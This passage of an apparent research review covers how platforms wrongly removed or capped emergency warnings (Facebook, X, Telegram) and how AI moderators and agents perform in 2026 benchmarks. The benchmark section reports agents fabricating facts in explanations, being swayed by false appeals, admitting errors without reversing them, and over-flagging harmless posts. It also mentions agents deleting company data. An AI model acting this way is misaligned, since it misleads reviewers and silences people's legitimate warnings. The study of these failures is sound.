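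Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised and attributed the error to a security problem with the three web domains. He denied that the column had anything to do with it. The three sites operated separately and had all published the column, so the coincidence is hard to overlook. But a security system could have produced the same pattern by mistaking something on the page for malicious code, without anyone at Meta objecting to the criticism.

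For an emergency office, the most worrying part of this case is the message that went with the block. Facebook falsely told everyone who had ever shared a *Reflector* article that the site posed a cybersecurity risk, and Stone said the company would not send them a correction. If Facebook made the same mistake about a county's evacuation map, residents who had just read that the site was dangerous might not tap the link to it in a phone alert, even though the alert system was working.

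The *Reflector* lost little, because Facebook supplied only 2–3% of its traffic. It could also still post plain text on its Facebook page, and a county in the same position could use text posts to name evacuated streets. Other newsrooms were still worried. "We won't be sharing this editorial on our own Facebook page," the editorial board of *The Kansas City Star* wrote, "Just to be safe."

### Limits on posting and reading

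Twitter, which became X in July 2023, used to let programs post free of charge through its application programming interface (API). Weather offices relied on this to publish warnings within seconds. In February 2023 the company announced that it would start charging. It soon offered a free tier for accounts that posted fewer than 1,500 times a month, but the maker of a popular Japanese earthquake bot pointed out that a big earthquake with many aftershocks would use up the allowance (Fortune, 2023).

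The company also capped automated posts at 50 in any 24 hours. This comes to the same 1,500 posts over a 30-day month, but it prevents an office from saving posts in calm weather for an emergency. Under the monthly limit alone, an office that had posted little could have posted 300 times on the day of a tornado outbreak.

The cap of 50 posts a day was enough for most days and would cut an office off only on the days with the most warnings. Dean Iovino, a forecaster at the Mount Holly office, which serves the Philadelphia area, said the office came close to 50 warnings during a tornado outbreak on 1 April 2023. He thought it would have gone far past 50 when the remains of Hurricane Ida hit in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tornado, flood warnings might be delayed on Twitter*.

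Axios' *Twitter changes curbs automated Central Ohio weather alerts* (2023) reported that Twitter told the weather service it would not exempt public alerts from its limit on automated posts, and that the office in Wilmington, Ohio, stopped posting warnings automatically. A business would have had to pay at least $42,000 a month to automate more posts. Forecasters could still write each post by hand, but this would take minutes per warning, and a severe outbreak can bring dozens of warnings. A delay of a few minutes matters far more for a tornado than for a storm due the next day. The weather service also called Twitter a "supplemental" service and told followers not to rely on it as their main source.

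In mid-April the National Tsunami Warning Center told followers that the limit now prevented its account from posting every warning as it was issued. Staff promised to post by hand where they could. Gizmodo's *Twitter suspended, then unsuspended, API access for National Tsunami Warning account* (2023) reports that Twitter restored access two days later, and mentions no tsunami in the meantime. On 2 May, about a month after announcing the caps, Twitter exempted verified government and publicly owned services that post weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notices, according to Weatherboy's *Twitter to Allow Automated Weather Alerts from Government Agencies for Free* (2023).

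On 1 July 2023 Twitter began limiting how many posts people could view each day, at first to 600 for most accounts without a subscription. The company raised the limits within hours, but some weather service forecasters who had reached theirs could not see the reports that storm spotters were sending them, or count how many they had missed. The May exemption did not help because it applied only to posting.

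#### Japan after the exemption

Kumamoto Prefecture, in southern Japan, ran into the posting cap two months after the company had announced its exemption. The prefecture's system published a separate warning for each of its 45 cities, towns and villages, so a single round of warnings would use 45 of the day's 50 posts. Officials also feared that rejected posts would clog their own system and delay warnings on their website and other social media, so they stopped posting on X on 5 July 2023. The Japan Times reports that Fukuoka Prefecture also stopped, while Kagoshima Prefecture gave up automatic posting and had staff write warnings by hand, most urgent first.

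None of the prefectures reported complaints from residents. The prefectures still had email, websites, the Line messaging app, smartphone apps and L-Alert, a system that passes warnings to broadcasters. The lack of complaints is mildly reassuring, but residents who don't know about a warning wouldn't know to complain. Kumamoto's worry about its internal system deserves more attention than it has had, because when one program sends a warning to every channel, a fault on the least important channel can delay all the others.

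The most serious known case was on January 1, 2024, when a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula at 4:10 p.m. and the country's weather agency issued its first major tsunami warning since 2011. Just over two hours after the earthquake, the disaster-information account NERV announced that X was limiting its posts. NERV's Japanese version has about 2 million followers. Gehirn, a private security company, runs the account with the weather agency's approval and receives the agency's warnings over a dedicated line.

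Creative Collaboration's *Twitter/X appears to restrict Japanese emergency alert account hours after earthquake* (2024) reports that NERV's $100-a-month plan allowed 100 automated posts a day. The article also says that NERV had turned down the $5,000 plan because it was already losing money, and that the previous August it had stopped posting about power cuts and evacuations to stay within the cap. It puts the interruption at almost three hours. X then registered NERV's accounts as a "Public Utility", and automatic posting resumed at 9 p.m., according to The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk’s X blocked natural disaster warning, information account*.

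The timing limits the harm that the cap could have done. NERV was still posting when the first tsunami warning went out, and broadcasters were shouting at viewers to run. NERV's own app, downloaded almost 4 million times, did not depend on X. Followers on X missed the later updates that evening, when many were waiting to learn whether they could go home. The cap applied only to automated posting, so it did not stop people from typing and posting rumours after the earthquake. Nobody has shown that NERV's silence on X made the rumours worse, but it removed a reliable source for people checking them.

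The exemption for government and publicly owned services had existed for eight months by then. NERV did not qualify because it was neither, even though its warnings came straight from the weather agency. X could evidently lift the cap within hours of deciding to, which suggests the delay came from deciding who qualified.

### News blocks in Australia and Canada

In the cases described so far, platforms blocked warnings by accident or as a side effect of pricing. Companies and governments have also deliberately blocked whole categories of content that included warnings.

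On 18 February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia in a dispute over a proposed law that would make platforms pay publishers. The block also emptied official pages, including those of the Bureau of Meteorology and some state health and emergency services. Facebook said these pages should not have been affected and began restoring them the same day. News returned about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law. Broadcasters and the agencies' own websites operated normally throughout.

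Meta began a similar block in Canada in August 2023, over a similar law. Later that month a wildfire forced about 20,000 people out of Yellowknife, and other fires destroyed homes around Kelowna. Government pages stayed up this time, so residents could read evacuation orders on Facebook, but they could not share links to local news. Some posted screenshots instead, which can keep circulating after the evacuation zone changes.

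The Canadian news block is harder to classify as a failure because Meta intended it. For people in Yellowknife who followed local news on Facebook, the effect was much the same as a wrongful removal, except that it lasted through the whole evacuation and an appeal would not have reversed it.

### Russian restrictions on Telegram

The most serious claims of harm come from Russia, where officials use the messaging app Telegram to warn the public about Ukrainian drones and missiles. In February 2026 the state media regulator tightened its restrictions on the app, citing fraud and criminal use, and people across the country had trouble with images, videos and voice messages. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, said the government wanted to push people onto Max, a state-backed rival. Vyacheslav Gladkov, governor of the Belgorod region on the Ukrainian border, said he worried that the disruption would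 keep people from getting emergency notifications during air attacks, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Downplays Impact of Telegram Restrictions on Frontline Communications* (2026).

Russia also shuts down mobile internet during attacks, on the grounds that drones can use it to navigate. According to Pertsev's *How are we supposed to communicate* (2025), the first shutdown in Belgorod, in November 2025, surprised even the regional administration. Governor Gladkov wrote that it was disrupting alerts. The following March, he said that a lack of information "quite often leads to death, injuries and destruction", according to The Moscow Times' *Internet Outages Costing Russian Lives, Belgorod Governor Warns* (2026). He was talking about the internet shutdowns, not the limits on Telegram. His claim is more believable because he had little to gain from criticising Moscow in wartime, but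 he gave no cases.

In June 2026, Russians complained that Telegram notifications no longer arrived unless they used a virtual private network, which disguises a phone's traffic, according to Lenta.ru's *Россияне пожаловались на блокировку одной функции в Telegram* (2026). That same month, Apple removed Max, the replacement for Telegram, from its App Store and cut off its notifications. A Russian minister put the number of iPhone users affected at more than 20 million, and Max advised them to open the app from time to time, according to The Moscow Times' *Apple Removes Kremlin-Backed Messaging App Max From App Store* (2026). That advice doesn't help people who are asleep when a missile is on its way.

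By early July, a web version had restored notifications for 5.3 million people, according to a company figure in Life.ru's *В России 5,3 млн пользователей iOS подключили уведомления в «Максе»* (2026). That was about a quarter of those affected, if the minister's number is right. Sergei Obukhov, a member of the Russian parliament, then called on the government to unblock Telegram. He said border regions were crying out over the loss of attack warnings, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *У російській Думі розповіли про вплив санкцій на додаток Мах*.

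The best candidate for a case in which people died because a Telegram warning failed to arrive is a 2025 drone attack on a factory in the city of Izhevsk, which killed three people and injured 35. Local media reported that residents could not see Telegram warnings because mobile internet was disrupted. Na Svyazi, a digital rights project that campaigns against Russia's internet shutdowns, argued that the dead could have survived with a timely warning. But no siren had sounded either, according to *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026), so the deaths cannot be attributed to Telegram alone. The article also cites an estimate that at least 36 civilians died in the summer of 2026 in strikes for which the authorities did not activate sirens, but this does not show how many of the victims would have seen a message on their phones.

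In the Russian cases, a single cause disables more warning channels at once than in the American and Japanese ones. A shutdown cuts off Telegram, emergency apps and government websites together. The government keeps a list of approved services that should still work, including Max and the emergency ministry's app, but a Russian lawyer told Antoniuk that their notifications may fail because they pass through Google systems that are not on the list. Text alerts don't need mobile data, but people in seven regions told *Novaya Gazeta Europe* that they almost never received them.

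### What case reports can establish

The interruptions outside Russia lasted from half an hour to several weeks, and other channels were available in each case.

| Case | Length of interruption | Some channels still available |
|---|---|---|
| Sands's post on the Ukiah fire, 2024 | 35 minutes | Replacement post, police at the scene, unreliable text alerts |
| NERV on X, 2024 | Almost 3 hours | NERV's app, television |
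| Spann's accounts, 2024 | About 6 hours | Television, X |
| *Kansas Reflector* links, 2024 | About 7 hours for most | Its website, text-only posts |
| Tsunami center's automatic posts, 2023 | About 2 days | Manual posts, weather apps, radio and television |
| Columbia forecast office's page, 2018 | Nearly 3 weeks | Weather radio, website |

All but the first lasted longer than the two hours that residents may have to escape a fire.

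No deaths were documented in these six cases, but this is limited evidence that the removals were harmless. Someone who never saw a deleted post has no reason to mention it to an investigator, and none of the reports surveyed the people who might have read it. Journalists, however, were looking for harm and had a strong incentive to publish it. If removals had regularly trapped people in burning towns, a reporter would probably have found a family who described it. Small delays affecting many people would be much harder to detect.

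Case reports also cannot give a rate of wrongful removal. The Post found more than 40 removed posts, but nobody knows how many emergency posts people published during those 20 fires. Forty removals would be 1% of 4,000 posts but only 0.01% of 400,000. Meta publishes error rates for its removals in general, but an average over all of Facebook could be very low even if a few fire pages constantly lost posts. Wink was losing about one post a day, which mattered more to residents who relied on his page than the average across Facebook.

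The reports show that these failures happen and, in several cases, how they happen. Unconnected people in different states received the same spam notice for the same kinds of links, so individual mistakes by users are an unlikely explanation. Forecasters could predict the day when a posting cap of 50 would be too low, and a bot maker foresaw NERV's problem almost a year in advance. This evidence is enough to justify fixing the faults, even if nobody can say how many people they have affected.

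Meta could learn much more from records it probably already has. For each evacuation order in the public archive of US alerts, it could count the posts from that area that its software removed while the order was in force, and how many of them it later restored. These counts would still leave out wrongful removals that nobody appealed, and the posts that people like Oakley decided not to write.

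## Platforms' own figures on wrongful removals

Meta publishes the precision of its removals, which is the share that were correct, and their false positive volume, which is the number that were wrong. The company first released worldwide precision figures in December 2025, so they don't cover the summer of 2024, when Facebook removed dozens of posts about wildfires.

### How Meta counts its mistakes

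To estimate precision, Meta samples posts it has acted against, and people label each one as breaking the rules or not. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. The sample includes many languages and covers most of the company's enforcement.

To count wrongful removals, Meta measures precision separately for different rules, works out how many removals under each were wrong, and adds up the results, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). It separates the rules because it enforces some far more often than others. Each quarter Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of posts for spam, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. The total includes errors by both human reviewers and software.

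Spam dominates any overall figure. Suppose Facebook removes 300 million posts for spam, 92% of them correctly, and 10 million under another rule, 60% of them correctly. Overall precision, the share of all removals that were correct, is still 91%. The public would barely notice the second rule's poor record in that figure, even if that rule was removing footage of a fire.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision for the quarter above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* gives the company's counts for the same quarter as more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day across both.

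Meta said it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts that people published in the quarter. If the total was 200 billion, the share would be about 0.026%, or one post in 3,800. By the end of the first half of 2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them in January 2025. It did this partly by looking for fewer kinds of violation and concentrating on illegal and severe ones. This should protect many harmless posts, but Meta still prioritized fraud and scams, and an urgent warning with an unfamiliar link can look like a scam.

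### What counts as a correct removal

The people who label the sample apply Meta's rules as written. A page that posts evacuation notices every few minutes may have broken the rule against posting "at very high frequencies". If the labeller decides it did, the removal counts as correct and is included in the 91%, even though it took down a public warning.

Changes in how reviewers label content can also change the figures when nothing has changed on the platform. In late 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views containing nudity appeared to rise because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Precision is a different measure, but it also depends on human labels, so a change of a point or two is weak evidence that enforcement has improved or worsened.

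Neither measure accounts for how long a post was down or how many people it was meant to reach. A post removed for ten minutes counts the same as one that was never restored, and a post with three readers counts the same as one that 37,000 people were waiting for.

### How likely is Meta to remove a genuine warning?

A precision of 91% means that 91% of the posts Meta removed broke its rules. The remaining 9% is therefore not the chance that Meta will remove any given warning. To estimate that chance, a volunteer needs to know what share of genuine warnings Meta removed.

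Precision can improve even when warnings are no less likely to be removed. If a platform removes 450 million posts that broke its rules and 50 million that did not, its precision is 90%. If more spam then raises the number of rule-breaking posts it removes to 900 million, precision rises to about 95%, although the platform still removes 50 million harmless posts.

Bayes' rule connects the two questions. For warnings that break no rule,

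P(removed | warning) = P(warning | wrongly removed) × P(wrongly removed) / P(warning).

The vertical bar means "given". Meta's figures give a rough value for P(wrongly removed), the share of all posts that the company removes by mistake. P(warning) is the share of all posts that are genuine warnings. The remaining term is the share of Meta's wrongful removals that were warnings, which can't be calculated from the precision figures.

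To show how much that term matters, this example uses the 52.7 million wrongful removals from the third quarter of 2025 and assumes that there were 200 billion posts, of which 2 million were genuine warnings or relays of them.

| Warnings as a share of wrongful removals | Warnings wrongly removed | Chance that Meta removes a given warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 527 | 0.026% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 52,700 | 2.6% |
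| 1 in 100 | 527,000 | 26% |

Precision is the same in all three rows. In the first row, warnings make up the same share of wrongful removals as of all posts, so a warning is no more likely to be wrongly removed than the average post. In the third row, Meta removes more than a quarter of warnings.

The first row is probably too optimistic, because warnings resemble spam in ways that holiday photographs do not. One volunteer in California lost about a post a day in the late summer of 2024, a rate far above one in 3,800. But reporters found that volunteer because of the losses, so we can't use this case to judge which of the other rows is more accurate.

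A general audit of removed posts would probably include too few hazard warnings to show how often platforms remove them by mistake. At 91% precision, about 900 of every 10,000 removed posts would be mistakes. If one mistake in 1,000 was a warning, a sample of that size would contain about one wrongly removed warning. Researchers could avoid this problem by starting with evacuation orders and counting how many of the posts that carried them were removed.

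### Mistakes that happen together

A yearly average also doesn't show when and where the mistakes happened. Suppose there are 1,000 evacuations in a year, volunteers publish 100 posts about each, and the platform wrongly removes 0.1% of all these posts, or 100. If the mistakes are scattered at random, about nine in ten evacuations lose no posts and almost all the others lose just one, which few residents would miss. If one fault causes all the mistakes, a single town can lose every post about its evacuation, even though the yearly rate is still 0.1%.

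A second volunteer's post gives little protection against a fault that removes both posts, just as a second warning channel gives little protection against a power cut that disables both. When Facebook removed every link to the *Kansas Reflector* in April 2024, readers flooded the newsroom with messages asking what had happened, according to The Star's *Facebook wrecked this news outlet’s account. It’s hard to trust social media* (2024). If people had shared each of the site's roughly 6,000 articles 100 times, the removals would have totalled 600,000, only about 1% of the wrongful removals that Meta counted in the third quarter of 2025.

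Meta reported that a bug in the last quarter of 2025 more than doubled false positives during "a very brief period". Its summary does not give the dates, the region or the kind of post affected. At the previous quarter's rate, a one-day doubling would add about 570,000 wrongful removals but raise the quarterly total by only about 1%. Meta disclosed the bug on 19 March 2026, at least eleven weeks after it occurred, too late to help an emergency office choose another channel.

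Emergencies may increase the number of wrongful removals. Meta says major events can temporarily increase enforcement and, with it, the number of false positives. If the company removes twice as many posts and the same share are wrong, it makes twice as many mistakes. Meta does not name any events there, and a wildfire in one county is much smaller than a war or an election. But in the first half of 2026, real-world events raised the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook from about 0.15% to 0.20%. A model tuned on an ordinary month has to classify a different mix of posts during such events.

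### The move to AI-led enforcement

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would bring more advanced AI systems into enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Meta compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment and tracks the systems' accuracy afterwards.

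Most of the early results concern harmful content that the systems caught. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had spotted. Another helped cut user reports about impersonators of the most imitated celebrities by more than 80%. In a broader test, views of advertisements containing scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. Only the result on sexual solicitation includes a figure for mistakes, and a model can get much better at recognising solicitation without improving on evacuation notices.

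The signals behind two of the company's success stories could also appear in legitimate activity during a disaster. In one, the AI detected a hijacked account after someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. An emergency office that brings in relief staff during a fire might do all three in an afternoon. Facebook locked out weather forecasters in 2018 partly because several people shared a login. In the other, the AI identified a fake shop from a real company's logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. A county evacuation map could look similar, since it may well display the county's seal on a mapping company's domain. The newer systems use more context, so they may be able to distinguish these cases from real abuse.

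The wider language coverage should help more directly. Meta's earlier systems covered around 80 languages, and the new ones work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, so they may classify warnings in less widely spoken languages more accurately.

#### The reported 90% target

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported on how far Meta planned to automate content moderation. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the coverage, describes an aim to exceed 90% automation by late 2026, which sounds like a target for all moderation. But The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* and heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cover the same report, both limit the 90% to certain types of content.

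凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese account, also reports the plan, citing four people familiar with it. It says about half of human review requests were replaced in 2026, whereas The Decoder dates this to 2025. Meta's two March announcements give no percentage. The 90% figure is therefore a reported plan for some content, not a published target for everything on Facebook and Instagram.

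It also refers to work that people used to do, not to removals that were already automatic. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that Meta took down more than 20 million violent or graphic posts in the second quarter of 2025, and that 97% of them never reached users, probably because AI caught them first. Human reviewers mostly handled posts that software could not settle, so replacing them changes who judges the doubtful cases, which probably include evacuation notices that look a little like spam.

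According to The Decoder, language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations in Meta's tests since March. If reviewers removed 100 posts, 91 of them correctly, models with 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer wrong ones would remove about 100 posts correctly and 8 wrongly. Their precision would be about 93%, slightly higher than the reviewers' 91%. However, the "errors" in Meta's tests may include violations that people missed as well as harmless posts that they removed.

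Some employees dispute the improvement. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove or hide harmless content, and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout. heise reports that critics inside the company consider its performance measures inadequate, which Meta rejects. Both sides may be biased, since employees face layoffs and Meta could save billions of dollars, although it denies that cost is the motive. A breakdown of mistakes by topic would help settle the dispute more than another overall percentage.

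The models learned partly from past decisions by human reviewers. If reviewers routinely treated links to a fire map as spam, a model could learn to do the same and apply it everywhere at once. heise reports that the training material included decisions on appeals. That should help, because appeals correct such mistakes, but not with the many wrongful removals that nobody appealed.

### Disabled accounts and appeals

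Precision covers pieces of content, so it does not show how often Meta disables an account by mistake. The Oversight Board first considered account bans in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published on 4 June 2026. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it, but it had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts in general.

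The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Many commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation material they had never posted. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, or that they had paid for a subscription promising round-the-clock support and still got no useful help.

Mistakenly banning a person can also silence a page they run. FOX 9's *Facebook bans Minnesota radio exec after AI flags news posts* reports that a radio executive named Glaser lost his own account and a local history page on which he was lead administrator. The state attorney general's office raised the case with Facebook. Platforms can also wrongly ban a page directly. The Oversight Board (2025) overturned the removal of four posts and a page covering local news in Somaliland.

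The Board criticised the steps that lead up to a ban. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, but instead stops them from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. A volunteer who never broadcasts live could receive warnings, keep posting as normal and then lose the account permanently. The Board also criticised Meta's pages for contradicting each other on how many strikes lead to a 30-day posting ban.

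#### What a fair appeal needs

The Board argued that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. Software given the same post and the same instructions will usually reach the same answer. The Board wants people to review borderline cases, above all when a single violation is enough for a ban. It also wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, and suggested letting them attach a tag such as "it's news reporting". A tag for emergency information would fit that suggestion well, but spammers would soon learn to use it, so someone would have to check the tagged posts.

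Meta has committed to answering the Board's formal recommendations publicly, but the Board made none in this case because it was a pilot. It set out principles for the industry instead. Meta said it would respond in two months, according to Poynter. In its March plan, Meta had already promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. This partly addresses the Board's concern about automated appeals, but Meta did not mention appeals over single posts there or set a deadline for the change.

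Meta is also rolling out an AI support assistant that can explain why a post was removed and how to appeal. It typically answers in under five seconds and could save time for a volunteer who already knows that a post is missing.

The Board also asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and in which regions and languages. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some of this information. All but the smallest platforms must send a public database their reasons for individual removals and account suspensions, including whether software made the decision. Each entry is dated, so a researcher could look for a jump in removals on the day of a Greek wildfire. But the database does not contain the posts themselves, so the researcher could not pick out the evacuation notices. The law also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content" from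 the duty to give reasons. A platform that mistook a volunteer's fire updates for commercial spam might therefore leave their removal out of the database.

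## Experiments and incidents involving AI moderators and agents

Researchers can give AI moderators test cases with known answers to study how they judge individual posts, which platforms' published statistics don't show. In experiments published in 2026, models often decided without finding the evidence they needed, and rewriting a policy did not reliably change their verdicts as intended. Outside moderation, AI agents with valid permissions have deleted company data and interrupted services.

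### From spam filters to agents

The simplest spam filters exclude accounts that post too often. *On Identifying Disaster-Related Tweets* (2017) excluded everyone who tweeted more than 15 times a day, to keep spammers and bots out of its data on public reactions to disasters. The same rule would exclude the weather office near Philadelphia that issued nearly 50 warnings in one day in April 2023.

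A trained classifier is more flexible because it learns from posts that people have labelled as spam or harmless, and can weigh wording, links and repetition together. But it keeps applying the distinction in its training examples. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that the classifier may need newly labelled data or retraining when a platform changes its policy.

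A platform can give a language model its written policy along with each post, then change a rule by editing a sentence. Running the model on every post is slow and expensive for a large platform. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies typically use language models only for cases that smaller, faster models can't settle.

Putting a rule in a language model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, explain that the model's developer also gives it instructions, which take priority over the platform's. They conclude that language models should be used only to assist human moderators.

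An AI agent can look for evidence before it decides, and then carry out the decision itself. *Tool-MCoT* (2026) describes an early step toward this, a small model that can call tools to read the text in an image, describe the picture or identify objects in it. A full agent could also open the profile of the account that posted the image, follow links and search other websites.

Suppose a volunteer posts the same evacuation order, with an unfamiliar link, to a dozen local groups. A classifier might give the post a high spam score because of the repetition and the link. A language model might recognise that the spam policy is meant to stop deception, but it could judge only from the post itself. An agent could find the county's alert and leave the post up, but if it made the wrong decision, it could delete every copy, disable the account and block the link.

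### The MIRAGE benchmark

In *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents investigate using MIRAGE, a benchmark of 750 tasks. The first page the agent sees often points to the wrong action, and the decisive evidence is on another page. The tasks cover Wikipedia edits (300), refunds and fraud in an online shop (300), and Reddit moderation (150). The researchers based the tasks on real cases but ran them on copies of the sites, with invented users and histories.

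In one Reddit task, a spam detector has flagged a user for linking to the same project in three communities. The user's history shows a programmer sharing a free charting tool, first at launch, then a month later after an update, and finally with a demonstration. The posts have different titles and suit their communities, so the correct action is to approve the flagged post.

The published results cover eight models on a sample of 115 tasks. An agent earned full marks for the best action, 0.8 for an acceptable alternative and nothing for any other choice. For example, referring a fraudulent order to a person instead of refusing it would score 0.8. The researchers also ran the tasks with hints about where to look.

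| Tasks | Number in sample | Range of decision scores without hints | Average change in required pages visited, with hints | Average change in decision score, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 35 | 41.1–62.3% | +3.2 points | 0 |
| Online shop | 50 | 32.0–54.8% | +16.0 points | +11.4 points |
| Reddit | 30 | 44.0–76.7% | +9.0 points | +7.9 points |

On Reddit, Mistral Small 4 scored lowest and Qwen-3 235B highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% and GPT-5.1 scored 60.0%. There were only 30 tasks, each worth more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers chose cases with misleading first impressions, so the scores do not measure error rates for ordinary posts.

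Agents often chose the right action without finding the reason for it. Sakib and colleagues had another language model score each explanation against the known facts, and checked a sample of its scores against human ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations on Reddit scored 28.0%, far below the score for its decisions. On tasks that depended on a user's history, the eight models together scored 70.8% for decisions and 5.0% for explanations. Guessing from appearances can work well when they suggest the right answer, but it is a poor way to judge evacuation notices that look like spam.

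The agents' explanations included fabricated facts in 12.6% of 2,424 runs, such as details from pages the agent had never opened. The rates for Reddit without hints were higher, from 13.3% to 32.2% depending on the model. The checking software looked for each claim in the known facts and the pages visited, so it could have mistaken an unusual paraphrase for a fabrication. Even so, a human reviewer can't assume that an agent checked the county's website just because its explanation mentions it.

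#### What hints changed

The hints, such as an instruction to check a user's actual comments, contained keywords from the known answer. Agents given these hints visited more of the required pages, but their decisions did not always improve. On Wikipedia tasks, the average gain was zero and five of the eight models did worse, including Qwen-3 32B, which lost 13.0 points.

The reported gains may be somewhat inflated because the researchers tried two kinds of hint and used the better score for each model and type of task, which can raise the average even if hints do nothing. Even so, hints did not improve results on the Wikipedia tasks. Sakib and colleagues suggest that those tasks required agents to reject a convincing story on the first page, and that hints exposed the contradiction but did not help agents resolve it.

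A platform could permanently give its moderation agent a similar hint by telling it to look for an official alert before removing an evacuation post. The Reddit results suggest this would help, but they do not suggest that the agent would reliably act on what it found.

#### Why an evacuation post is a similar problem

As with the programmer's links, a moderator can immediately see the features that make an evacuation post look like spam, but has to check the county's alert to confirm that the post is legitimate.

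The closest match in MIRAGE to checking a hazard post against an official alert is a set of six Reddit tasks in which agents had to compare a post with its original source. Agents visited 75.0% of the required pages, more than in any other Reddit category, but their decision score was the lowest, at 40.4%. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason to doubt that access to official alerts alone would be enough for agents to judge hazard posts correctly.

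Real emergencies can be harder than the tasks in the MIRAGE benchmark because a volunteer may post before the official alert, when the evidence needed to settle the question may not exist yet. An agent that searched carefully and found nothing could wrongly conclude that the post was false. Every MIRAGE task has an answer somewhere on the site, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents recognize that a danger may be real even if no alert has been issued.

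#### Appeals to an agent

The researchers also tested appeals on some of the Reddit and shop tasks. When an agent had decided correctly, they sent it a plausible but false complaint. The GPT agent changed to a wrong decision in 60.0% of these cases and the Gemini agent in 52.0%. When an agent had decided wrongly, they sent it accurate evidence from a third party. GPT, Gemini and Qwen-3 32B fully corrected none of these mistakes, and Qwen-3 235B corrected 11.1%.

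In some cases, an agent accepted the evidence and admitted its mistake but did not reverse the ban or issue the refund. A volunteer who sent in the county's order could similarly receive an apology while their post stayed offline. A platform that tests its appeals should therefore check whether the post was restored.

#### Newer models

Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and some may investigate much better, so the scores should not be taken as the limit of what agents can do now. Larger models did not consistently score higher within MIRAGE. The small Qwen-3 8B scored 64.0% on Reddit, ahead of GPT-5.1 by only about one task. Sakib and colleagues left 635 tasks for others to use, so developers could test newer agents on cases that did not influence the published results.

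Other 2026 experiments include later OpenAI models, but they test how a model judges text it is given, not whether it can find missing evidence.

### How often models flag harmless posts

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests AI moderators on whether they correctly flag about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests, roughly half of them harmful. The models made very different mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and missed 19.4% of the harmful ones.

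On a platform where most posts are harmless, even a false-alarm rate below 10% could make most flags wrong. Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts are harmful. At GPT-5.4 mini's rates, a moderator would flag about 160 of the 200 harmful posts and about 950 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. This example is pessimistic because one of the seven tests consists partly of harmless requests written to look dangerous, and a platform would probably filter posts before they reached a language model.

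Sending uncertain cases to people helps reduce errors. In Hu's tests, every model made fewer errors on the remaining items when it could hand off those it was least confident about. But Llama-3.1-8B was often confident when it was wrong. On harmless items, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 73 percentage points. If a platform sent human reviewers only the cases in which the model was unsure, they would not see hazard warnings that it had confidently but wrongly flagged.

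### What happens when the policy changes

A platform that learned it was removing evacuation notices might add an exception to its spam policy. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models respond properly when the rule changes. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two older open models the same texts under three rules, which concerned offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm.

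The models relied too much on surface wording and often flagged jokes, quotations and mild expressions that the rule allowed. They also tended to give the same verdict under the rule on intent and the rule on instructions when the two rules called for different verdicts. The answer key came from scores that GPT-4.1 assigned, so some apparent errors could be mistakes in the key, but people who checked a sample largely agreed with it.

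A moderation model that reacts mainly to repetition and urgency could remove a volunteer's post repeating an evacuation order, even though Meta's spam policy is not meant to stop such posts. This could happen however clearly the policy explains its purpose.

Longer definitions may not solve this. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups use among themselves with pride or affection. Adding explicit definitions of hostile and friendly uses changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a different problem, in which minor changes to a policy's wording or presentation can change the verdict on the same post.

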